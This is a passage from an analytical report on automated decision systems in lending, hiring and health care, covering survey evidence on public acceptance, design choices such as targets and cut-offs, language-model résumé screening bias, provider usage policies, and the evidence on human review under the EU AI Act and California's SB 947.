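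When the participants then had to choose between better accuracy and less bias, most chose accuracy: 80 percent for prison sentences, 78 percent for insurance, 75 percent for mortgages and 68 percent for hiring. This gives little reason to think that the public would accept racial bias in exchange for accuracy. Unlike the study of firms, where using race carried a huge penalty, these cases involved a bias that favored brunettes, and the only way to eliminate it was to accept highly incorrect results for everyone. Participants also tended to see favoring one group as less harmful than penalizing another, even though the two can amount to the same thing when people compete for one job.

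Other choices depended more on the situation. When participants had to choose between fairness and hiding whose sensitive data had trained the software, 76 percent chose fairness for hiring, but 60 percent chose privacy for mortgages. In the hiring cases, the sensitive fact was a criminal record, which some participants thought an employer should know about anyway. In the mortgage cases, it was membership of a minority group, which participants feared lenders would use to discriminate. A firm can't assume that people will accept in one kind of decision what they accept in another.

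### Paid respondents and invented cases

All these surveys recruited their respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, websites that pay people for small online tasks. Their users are not a representative sample of Americans, let alone of people elsewhere. Martin and Waldman respond that they wanted to learn which features affect judgments, not what percentage of the population holds a view. That is a reasonable defense of the finding that race lowers ratings, but a weaker defense of the exact figure of 47 points.

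People also judge invented cases quickly. In the government study, respondents rated 30 cases each in about ten minutes. Seeing many similar cases in a row probably draws attention to whichever detail has changed. A real applicant sees one decision, may never read about the safeguards, and has to live with the result. The job seekers were closest to a real applicant's situation, but none of them lost a job because of their answers.

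Waldman and Martin acknowledge that the word "legitimate" is also ambiguous. One respondent may have taken it to mean lawful, and another to mean fair or correct.

### When acceptance and protection come apart

Even a perfect survey would measure only whether people accept a decision, not whether it is justified. In the study of firms, people rated a decision 44 points lower when the outcome was bad for the person affected, but the cases didn't say whether that person deserved the job or had a valid insurance claim. A correct refusal is bad for the applicant, but her dislike of it doesn't make it unjustified. People can also accept a wrong decision only because they don't know it was wrong.

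So a safeguard may reassure people without protecting them. In most of the published examples from the government study, the overseer was a "privacy professional" with no obvious expertise in parole or health care, yet adding the overseer raised ratings most for decisions of that kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because people relied too heavily on it. Survey respondents might be reassured by a human decision-maker who passes on the algorithm's errors.

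Human oversight can also work. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection, where staff decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. Staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than staff without it. The disparities were also smaller than the researchers estimated for the algorithm alone, though some of those differences were not statistically significant. The two experiments differ in their tasks and decision-makers and don't show whether oversight works in general, so a firm has to test its own reviewers.

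Other safeguards may protect people without reassuring them. A bias audit might uncover a flaw that caused 500 wrongful refusals, but job seekers valued such an audit less than any other safeguard. An impact assessment could lead a firm to abandon a harmful system before it refuses anyone, yet mentioning one lowered ratings in two of the four surveys of firms. A company that chose its safeguards by popularity might drop both and advertise an appeal instead. None of the surveys stated how often appeals succeeded, so a review board that never changed a decision would have received the same rating as one that reversed half of them.

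## The firm's choices in designing the system

By the time anyone appeals a decision or audits the system, the developer and the deployer have already chosen what to predict, which data to use, what form the model takes, where to set the cut-off, which cases go to a person and whether to automate the decision at all. These choices largely determine how many people will need to appeal, but refused applicants rarely hear about them.

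### What to predict

The hospital software that predicted health costs to find patients in need shows how much the choice of target matters. American hospitals and insurers run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to find these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

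The software predicted the following year's cost of care about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including practical barriers to seeing a doctor, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

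The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

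| What the model predicts | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer who wanted to find expensive patients would pick the first model, and one who wanted to find sick patients would pick the last. The right choice depends on what the program is for, so more data or a better learning method can't settle it.

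The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent on their measure. That was in 2019, so the study can't show what hospitals use today.

Lenders also choose what their models predict. A lender that switched from predicting late payment to predicting profit could end up seeking out people who struggle to pay, because those who eventually clear their debts also pay fees and extra interest.

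### Which data to allow

The health-care software did not use race, but leaving it out couldn't have prevented the bias, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers could measure the gap only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, so a car lender that wants to run the same check has to estimate each applicant's race from other information.

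The developer also has to exclude facts that predict well but shouldn't affect the decision, such as a job candidate's marital status. Otherwise, a learning algorithm will use them if they improve its predictions.

Every additional fact is also another chance for a mistake. Martin describes how the Red Cross turned Catherine Taylor down for a job because software had attributed someone else's damaging record to her. The same record later kept her out of federal housing until an official questioned the match. If each fact has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, a model that uses 10 facts will have at least one wrong for about 5 percent of applicants. With 137 facts, the number available to COMPAS, that rises to about 50 percent. Many of those errors won't change the outcome, but an applicant can check 10 facts much more easily than 137.

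### What form the model takes

A lender can use a scorecard that its staff can read or a complex model that nobody can follow step by step. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for readable models whenever the stakes are high.

The usual alternative is to keep the complex model and add a second, simpler one that explains its decisions. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be completely faithful, because then it would be the same as the original model and nobody would need the original. If the simpler model agrees with the complex one in 90 percent of cases and the disagreements are spread evenly, about 330 of the 3,300 people refused under cut-off B would get an explanation from a model that would have approved them.

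Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. She describes a short list of rules, based on age, sex and number of past offenses, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, however, accept that firms have to trade some accuracy for interpretability, because the more accurate advanced systems are becoming harder to interpret. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a loan application, and weaker for images and free text, which someone first has to turn into facts that a scorecard can use.

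A firm can settle the question for its own case by building both a complex model and a readable one. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, and the complex model would approve 60 more good borrowers and 20 fewer bad ones each year. The complex model would then earn the lender an extra $160,000 a year, or about $24 for each of 6,700 loans. Some lenders, but not all, would give up that money for a rule that lets staff notice a wrong entry. As a compromise, Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces a black box should at least report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

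Trade secrecy is a separate reason for using complex models. Competitors can easily copy a scorecard, so a developer may struggle to sell one, and applicants who know how it awards points can try to game it. Rudin objects that the developer profits from the secrecy while the model's mistakes harm other people. But a readable model doesn't have to be public, since a lender could use a scorecard that its staff and regulator understand without publishing it.

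Marabelli, Newell and Handunge (2021), in *The lifecycle of algorithmic decision-making systems*, treat the choice of model as strategic. Machine-learning models can handle more variables and keep learning from new data, but rejected job candidates increasingly sue, and an employer that can show how its system decided can more easily prove that the decision was not biased. The same evidence would help the candidate if the decision was biased, which may be why some employers prefer not to know how their systems decide.

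Martin argues that every decision process makes mistakes, and that a good one lets people identify them, judge whether they are acceptable and correct them. The developer of a model nobody can read can support this by showing users how a score compares with those of similar people, how much it would change if an input changed, and how to reopen a decision. Users who have these tools can take responsibility for the result. A developer who withholds them may take on accountability for the algorithm's role in the decision, because nobody else can catch its mistakes.

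She gives three reasons for this. First, developers are uniquely placed to build in ways of catching mistakes, as doctors are to give medical aid. Second, developers who sell to a court or a bank choose to join its decision process and should respect its norms, so a firm that won't explain its score shouldn't sell it where due process is expected. Third, making value judgments is part of an engineer's job.

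This claim is about moral responsibility and doesn't make a developer legally liable for damages. It also shouldn't excuse the company that deploys the system. A lender that buys an uninterpretable score when it could have bought an interpretable one has also made a choice, though it would probably prefer to blame the vendor.

### Where the cut-off lies

The same figures of $1,000 for a repaid loan and $5,000 for a default show what is at stake between the lender's two cut-offs.

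| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Earned on repaid loans | $7.2 million | $6.4 million |
| Lost on defaults | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Profit | $4.2 million | $4.9 million |
| Wrongful refusals | 800 | 1,600 |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 81% |

Cut-off B earns the lender $700,000 more than cut-off A but wrongly refuses 800 more people. A is therefore better overall if a wrongful refusal harms the applicant by more than $875 on average ($700,000 ÷ 800). If the applicants have to borrow elsewhere at 30 percent, each pays about $3,700 more over three years, and A is clearly better. If they can get the same loan from the next lender, each loses perhaps an hour, and B is better. The score doesn't determine which cut-off to use, because that depends on whether the lender counts the applicants' losses as well as its own.

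The same reasoning gives a rule for each applicant. If p is the probability that she repays, G the gain on a repaid loan and L the loss on a default, approving her is worthwhile when

p > L / (G + H + L)

A lender that ignores harm to the applicant sets H to zero and approves people who are more than 83 percent likely to repay. If H is $3,700, the threshold falls to 52 percent.

The $875 figure depends heavily on the assumed profit and loss. If a repaid loan earns $800 and a default loses $3,000, the figure falls to $325. It also leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower, who may face debt collectors and a ruined credit record. A leads to 300 more defaults than B. If each costs the borrower $2,000, the original $875 rises to $1,625, and A is better only when a wrongful refusal does more harm than that. Anyone who argues for a looser cut-off on behalf of applicants should also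 count the harm to those who default.

A firm still makes this judgment if it chooses the most accurate cut-off. Cut-off A gets 86 percent of decisions right and B only 81 percent, but choosing A for its accuracy means treating a refused good borrower and an approved bad one as equally serious mistakes. Few people would accept that in other settings. Martin points out that doctors would rather investigate a healthy patient than miss a cancer, and criminal courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. The preference can change even within one process, as when an employer wants to be generous about whom it interviews but strict about whom it hires.

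A lender could also pay to find out how many good applicants it refuses. There are 1,100 applicants whom A would approve and B would refuse. If the lender used B but approved a random 100 of them, about 73 would repay and 27 would default, at a net cost of about $62,000, or a little over 1 percent of its profit. The lender could then measure wrongful refusals near the cut-off instead of estimating them. But some of the 27 who defaulted would have been better off without the loan.

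### Which cases go to a person

The hospital in the health-care study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. It made no such request for patients below the 55th, so the choice of cost as the target also affected which patients doctors were asked to consider.

A lender could do the same by approving everyone above B, refusing everyone below A and sending the 1,100 in between to a loan officer. At $50 each, these reviews would cost $55,000, compared with $165,000 for reviewing all 3,300 applicants below B. The officer would see half of the 1,600 good applicants who score below B. The other 800 score below A and would be refused without review. These figures don't show whether the officer can pick out the good applicants better than the score does.

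Sending only borderline scores to a person works only if the score is roughly right. A misread pay slip or another person's criminal record can push a good applicant's score far below A, and the system then refuses her without human review. The lender therefore needs other reasons to refer a file to a person, such as missing data, contradictory records or an uncertain identity match.

### Whether to automate at all

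Martin suggests that the more important a decision is to society, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. This is a reasonable starting point, but it could keep a bad human process in place when an automated one would be better, as the bail study suggests. Her practical advice is more useful. She recommends that a firm compare the algorithm's mistakes with those of the people it would replace, including which groups the mistakes affect.

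A lender can test the software before launch by having it score applicants for several months while loan officers continue to decide without seeing the scores. The comparison will be incomplete, since only approved applicants can repay, but it will show how often the software and the officers disagree and about which applicants. Marabelli and colleagues warn that pressure to launch quickly works against this kind of testing. Software companies often release an unfinished product and fix it later, which is tolerable for a word processor but not for a system that judges people.

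### Publishing the design

A refused applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This may help her next time, but she still won't know why income should count, or whether the lender's mistakes mostly affect people like her. Philosophers Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò argue that such explanations show how the rule was applied without addressing whether it is justified. They propose "design publicity", which means publishing what people need to judge the rule itself.

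A firm would publish its goal and any constraints on it, such as equal treatment of men and women. It would also publish how it made these measurable and how well the system performed, including the data and tests behind that claim. To justify individual decisions, it would need separate proof that it applied the same rule to everyone.

One example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The goal sounds uncontroversial, but if the vendor trains the system only to maximize accuracy, letting in a terrorist counts as no worse an error than turning away a fan. A security expert, or a fan the system keeps misidentifying, could object to that choice without seeing any code.

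A lender using cut-off B might publish that its goal is profit within the limits of discrimination law, and that it counts a loan as bad if it falls 90 days behind within two years. It might explain that it chose the cut-off by assuming that a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, and that it put no value on harm to refused applicants. It might also report that 4.5 percent of approved loans go bad and that an estimated 20 percent of good applicants are refused. This would not reveal the weights in the model, but it would give a journalist or a regulator plenty to dispute, especially the lender's treatment of refused applicants.

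Design publicity might have exposed the problem in health care much earlier. Anyone who read that the software measured patients' need by the cost of their care could have asked which patients get less care than they need.

Felzmann and colleagues point out, however, that published information helps only if its audience can understand and use it, and that someone always selects what to disclose. A firm could publish an attractive goal and train its model on something else, or choose the test that makes it look best. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò want the public to be able to criticize the published justification and the firm to revise it. That works better for a hospital or a large bank, which critics are watching, than for a small lender whose statement nobody reads.

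They also think that people refused by mistake should accept the result as fair if the rule is justified and the firm applies it consistently. This is hard to defend to a good borrower who loses her home, but easier if the lender also lets her show that the prediction was wrong.

### Language models that screen people

A firm that asks a general-purpose language model to rank applicants still makes most of these choices, often without noticing. For example, if the firm doesn't choose which data to allow, the model receives everything in the résumé, including the applicant's name.

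Two studies from 2025 measured how such rankings treat different groups. In one of them, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models favored women and scored Black men lower than similarly qualified candidates. These gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

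In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks found that instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then favored Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percent.

The two studies disagree about Black men, so an employer can't assume it knows the direction of the bias. Both tested models that their developers have since replaced. An employer would need to test the current model with the employer's own instructions, and repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

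Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If a borderline applicant's résumé passes the screening in 70 percent of runs, two runs will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the employer runs the model only once, the applicant has a 30 percent chance of being rejected through bad luck. Taking the majority result of five runs cuts this to about 16 percent. A scorecard would give her the same score every time, though that score could be wrong.

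The companies that supply the models also restrict this use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, credit, housing, insurance, education and medicine. *Usage policies* (2025) referred to high-stakes "decisions", but the new version also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person, which seems to include an AI agent closing an application without formally deciding anything. The policy doesn't define adequate review. It separately prohibits evaluating people based on "social behavior" or "personal traits", but doesn't specify whether an employer may ask the model which applicants seem reliable.

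Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets more specific requirements. Before a firm acts on a recommendation in a high-risk area, a person with relevant training or experience must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. The firm must also clearly tell the person concerned that AI was used. In lending, these requirements apply to approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or rate, and producing a credit score for these purposes. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. Its summary also mentions employment screening and housing approvals.

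Anthropic has changed its position several times. An older policy listed automated decisions about employability and housing among its restricted uses. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see, excluding dealings between businesses. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

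Anthropic's disclosure rule can require more than the law does. A California lender doesn't have to give notice under the state's regulations on automated decisions if a loan officer properly reviews every recommendation. But if the lender uses Anthropic's model, its contract still requires it to tell the applicant about the AI.

Enforcement is the weak point, because Anthropic can warn, limit or suspend a customer but can't easily see whether a manager read the résumé before rejecting the applicant. The applicant isn't a party to the contract and may never learn that it exists.

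The policies may also hinder a safer design. A lender might want to replace a language model's judgments with a readable scorecard that imitates them. Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models' outputs to train another AI model without its permission, and a scorecard fitted to those outputs might count as an AI model.

### What outsiders can check

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias they found because they had the software's inputs, predictions and target, as well as the patients' later health. Most outsiders have much less, as the table shows for loan and job applicants.

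| Choice | What the applicant may be able to check | What usually only the firm or its vendor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A published definition | What the developer trained the model on, and which targets it rejected |
| Data | Her application and her credit report | The full list of inputs, and how often records are matched to the wrong person |
| Form of the model | Her own points, if the firm publishes a scorecard | The weights of an unpublished model, and how well simpler ones did |
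| Cut-off | A published number and her own result | The profits and losses behind it, and estimates of wrongful refusals |
| Referral to a person | Whether anyone contacted her | The rules for referral, and which files nobody opened |
| Automation | Any notice she received | Whether the firm compared the software with its staff |
| Language model | Any notice she received | The instructions, the model version and the results of repeated runs |

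Regulators and courts can demand much of what the last column lists, but only if the firm kept it. A lender that never built a simpler model has no comparison to provide, and an employer that ran a language model only once has no record of how often its answer would have changed on repeated runs.

The target and the cut-off are the easiest choices to disclose. A firm can describe each in a sentence or two without revealing its model to competitors, and both can affect thousands of people. Some lenders will worry that publishing the cut-off helps applicants game the score, but they could still publish how they weighed a default against a wrongful refusal, which applicants can't use to game it.

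## Human checks before a decision takes effect

When scoring software recommends refusing a loan, the lender can have a loan officer read the file and either confirm or reverse the refusal before the letter goes out. Her review may affect whether a law on automated decisions applies, but it doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes. It reduces the number of errors only if she sometimes disagrees with the software and is right more than half the time when she does.

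### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer needs information that the model lacks. If she sees only the facts that went into the score, she can only weigh them differently, and a well-tested model will often weigh them better. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software that reads timecards reports that an employee is chronically absent, but her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer who only rechecks the timecards will find that the absences are real and confirm the mistake.

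Looking for such information takes time, and many firms buy the software hoping to save time. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a company that reported cutting its hiring time by 90 percent with AI screening.

The reviewer also needs the authority to depart from the score without being penalized for it. If a loan officer reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bad loan is attributed to her, whereas nobody finds out if she lets a wrongful refusal stand. Some organizations add to this imbalance by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists this among the practices researchers should evaluate. The requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing. A firm could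 reduce that effect by also asking for written reasons in a random sample of agreements.

### Counting corrections and new errors

Of every 1,000 applicants a lender refuses under cut-off B, about 480 would have repaid. Suppose an officer reviews these refusals and reverses 30 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. She corrects 144 errors and makes 52 new ones, a net gain of 92. In general,

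net gain = W × a − R × b

where W and R are the numbers of wrong and right refusals, and a and b are the shares of each that she reverses.

The net gain also depends on the model. If a better model made 1,000 refusals and only 100 were wrong, the same officer would correct 30 errors and make 90 new ones. At her rates, review reduces errors only if more than a quarter of the refusals are wrong. A useful check can therefore become harmful when the firm improves its model, even if the officer works as before.

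Now suppose the officer mostly agrees with the system and reverses only 3 percent of the wrong refusals and 1 percent of the right ones. She corrects about 14 errors and makes about 5. At $50 a file, the lender pays $50,000 for about 9 fewer errors, or about $5,400 per error avoided. The officer who reversed more refusals cost about $540 per error avoided.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a review works. The officer with the net gain of 92 agrees with the software 804 times in 1,000. If she instead reversed 196 refusals at random, she would agree just as often, but would correct about 94 errors and make 102.

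The lender can tell these cases apart by tracking whether the people the officer approves repay their loans. About 73 percent of them (144 of 196) should repay. If the lender also approved a random sample of refused applicants, about 48 percent of those would repay, and the difference would show what her judgment adds. But with $1,000 earned on each repaid loan and $5,000 lost on each default, the lender would lose about $212,000 on a random sample of 100.

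A cheaper test uses old loans whose outcomes the lender knows. The lender mixes some of these files into the officer's work, marks them as refusals, and counts how many borrowers who repaid and how many who defaulted she would approve. The test is imperfect because the old borrowers all passed an earlier screening, so they differ from the people the system now refuses.

### Which cases to review

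A lender can have an officer approve every decision, review only the refusals, or review only uncertain cases. The table compares these arrangements for the 10,000 applicants under cut-off B, counting the 1,100 who score between cut-offs A and B as uncertain. We assume that the officer reverses 30 percent of wrong decisions and 10 percent of right ones in every group, including approvals.

| What the officer reviews | Files | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain | Change in the lender's profit, after $50 per review |
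|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 10,000 | 570 | 810 | −240 | −$1,060,000 |
| Every refusal | 3,300 | 480 | 170 | 310 | −$535,000 |
| Uncertain cases only | 1,100 | 240 | 30 | 210 | +$35,000 |

In this example, requiring an officer to sign off on every case produces more errors than no review at all. Only 300 of the 6,700 approvals are wrong, and to stop 90 of those bad loans, the officer turns away 640 people who would have repaid. A real officer might reverse far fewer approvals after reading hundreds of files with nothing wrong in them. She would then turn away fewer good borrowers, but she would also catch fewer bad loans.

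Reviewing every refusal avoids the most errors, but the 170 new defaults make it expensive for the lender. Applicants gain much more than the lender loses. They are about $1.4 million better off in total if a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $3,700 and a default costs a borrower $2,000.

Only the review of uncertain cases pays for itself. About 89 percent of the people the officer approves in that review would repay, which is above the 83 percent the lender needs to make a profit. In a case study of credit lending, HIIG, a Berlin research institute, also found human judgment especially important in ambiguous cases. However, borderline files may be as hard for the officer to judge as for the software, and her error rates would then be worse than the table assumes. She also never sees the applicants whom a data error has pushed far below A.

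The lender can also have the officer record her own decision before she sees the score, so that the score can't influence her initial reading of the file. Green cites experiments in which people working with an algorithm got better results when they were asked for a preliminary decision. The officer has to read every file properly, so this method suits 1,100 uncertain cases better than 10,000 applications. The lender also has to give her some applications the software approved, because if she receives only refusals, she knows the software's decision before she opens the file.

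Recording a reviewer's decisions before and after she sees the software's score shows how much the score influences her. Suppose she first approves 200 of 1,000 loan applications that the software refused, then changes 150 of those approvals to refusals after seeing the scores. The lender can see that she usually defers to the score when she disagrees with it, but it still has to find out whether those changes were improvements.

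### Evidence on human reviewers

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that most of the research gave little reason to expect any of these approaches to work reliably.

Some reviewers trusted the technology too much. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Others disagreed with it in harmful ways. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated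 advice, but didn't eliminate it.

More recent experiments have tested reviewers in hiring and lending. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers matched the quality of the work histories and used names and club memberships to signal whether each man was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Each participant completed one round without recommendations, one with recommendations balanced by race, and two with biased recommendations.

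Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favored one group, participants chose that group up to 90 percent of the time. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson told HR Dive. Participants followed the bias whether it matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, and experience in hiring made no clear difference. Even some who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be influenced by them.

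One intervention that did help was having some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking the test could make them 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job.

Participants in the experiment had little reason to reject any particular recommendation, because the candidates were about equally qualified. The problem was the racial pattern in the recommendations, which is hard to see in one short list. Likewise, a real manager can notice that software has misread a résumé, but she needs figures from many vacancies to notice that it recommends too few Black applicants.

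The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

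About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality in its predictions, and the rest got advice from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told the professionals which type they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic AI's discrimination.

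The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country and sometimes overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the software.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a reasonable reading, but the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same information. The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which was about 92 percent accurate for lending and 91 percent for hiring, compared with 84.5 percent for the fair version. The researchers had no separate test data to confirm these figures. Many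 real reviewers probably work under similar conditions, but the experiment can't show how well they would do under better ones.

Human reviewers have improved decisions in some settings. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, perhaps partly because they know what the caller reported, while the tool relies on county records. A loan officer who sees only the application form may not do as well. In the field experiment on child protection in *Better Together?*, staff who used an algorithm also produced smaller disparities than staff without it.

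### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

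These duties address the reviewer's authority, and "support" could be read to include enough time. But Article 14 doesn't require the reviewer to have information that the system lacks, a person to approve each decision, or anyone to show that the oversight reduces errors. A bank could arguably comply by employing a trained officer who can override any score but never gets information that would give her a reason to do so.

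The Joint Research Centre's experiment also casts doubt on how much reviewers' awareness of the risks helps. The professionals with the generic AI knew its advice could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Because the duties for credit-scoring systems don't apply yet, developers and lenders still have time to test whether their own reviewers do better.

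### California's law on firing

California set a more specific duty for employers in Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The act covers only the discipline and termination of employees. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and would have protected independent contractors.

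Under the final text of California's SB 947 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not discipline or fire someone by relying solely on an automated system. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the act doesn't define "primarily relies" and says litigation over the phrase is likely.

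Under this rule, the reviewer can stop the employer from using the output, but the act doesn't ensure that she has the information to reach the right conclusion. She may consult personnel files, work samples or witness interviews, but the act also lets her use only the data behind the system's output. An earlier version of the bill, shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), required an "independent investigation". Under the final wording, a reviewer could apparently recheck the timecards and corroborate the firing of the employee on protected leave. Other laws might still make that firing illegal, but the review wouldn't have prevented it.

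Asking a reviewer to corroborate a decision may encourage agreement, since a person looking for support may pay less attention to evidence against it. The act also doesn't specify how much time or training the reviewer should have. It prohibits retaliation against employees who assert their rights or help enforce the act. That might protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a firing, but the provision seems aimed mainly at the employee facing discipline.

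The burden of proof gives employers a reason to document the review. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the act. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the rules, but legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each firing counts as one violation, an employer that skipped the review for 100 firings might face $50,000 in penalties, plus any other remedies a court orders.

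### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who prevents few of an algorithm's errors may still be blamed for the rest. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the companies and the police leadership were more responsible, because they chose to supply and use such a system.

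He also argues that the promise of human oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about COMPAS, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentences can't improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it.

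A lender could shift blame in much the same way by giving a loan officer two minutes per file, showing her only the facts behind the score, and then holding her responsible for every wrongful refusal she let stand. The software vendor could also blame her, on the grounds that she had the power to override the score.

Human review can arguably work when an organization tests it and uses it where the reviewer can improve the decision. Green doesn't argue for abandoning human involvement. He wants government agencies to publish evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt an algorithm. He doubts that training and better design would fully solve the problem, because judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and agencies usually adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff.

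Reviewers have the most difficulty improving on the software's decisions when they have only the same facts the software used. A loan officer who phones an applicant's employer about a misread pay slip only needs to find out what the applicant earns, which doesn't require her to predict defaults better than the software does.

Testing would also make it harder to blame the officer unfairly. A lender could record how many refusals each officer reviewed, how long she had for each file, how many she reversed and how many of those borrowers repaid. If officers with two minutes per file reversed 3 percent of wrongful refusals and officers with twenty minutes reversed 30 percent, the lender would have good evidence that its own staffing decision caused many of the errors.

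## Notice, reasons, correction and appeal

A lender that checks refusals before sending them decides which files a loan officer opens. After a refusal is sent, the applicant usually has to start any review herself. She first has to learn that software was involved and why it counted against her. She can then try to get wrong facts corrected and ask a person to reconsider.

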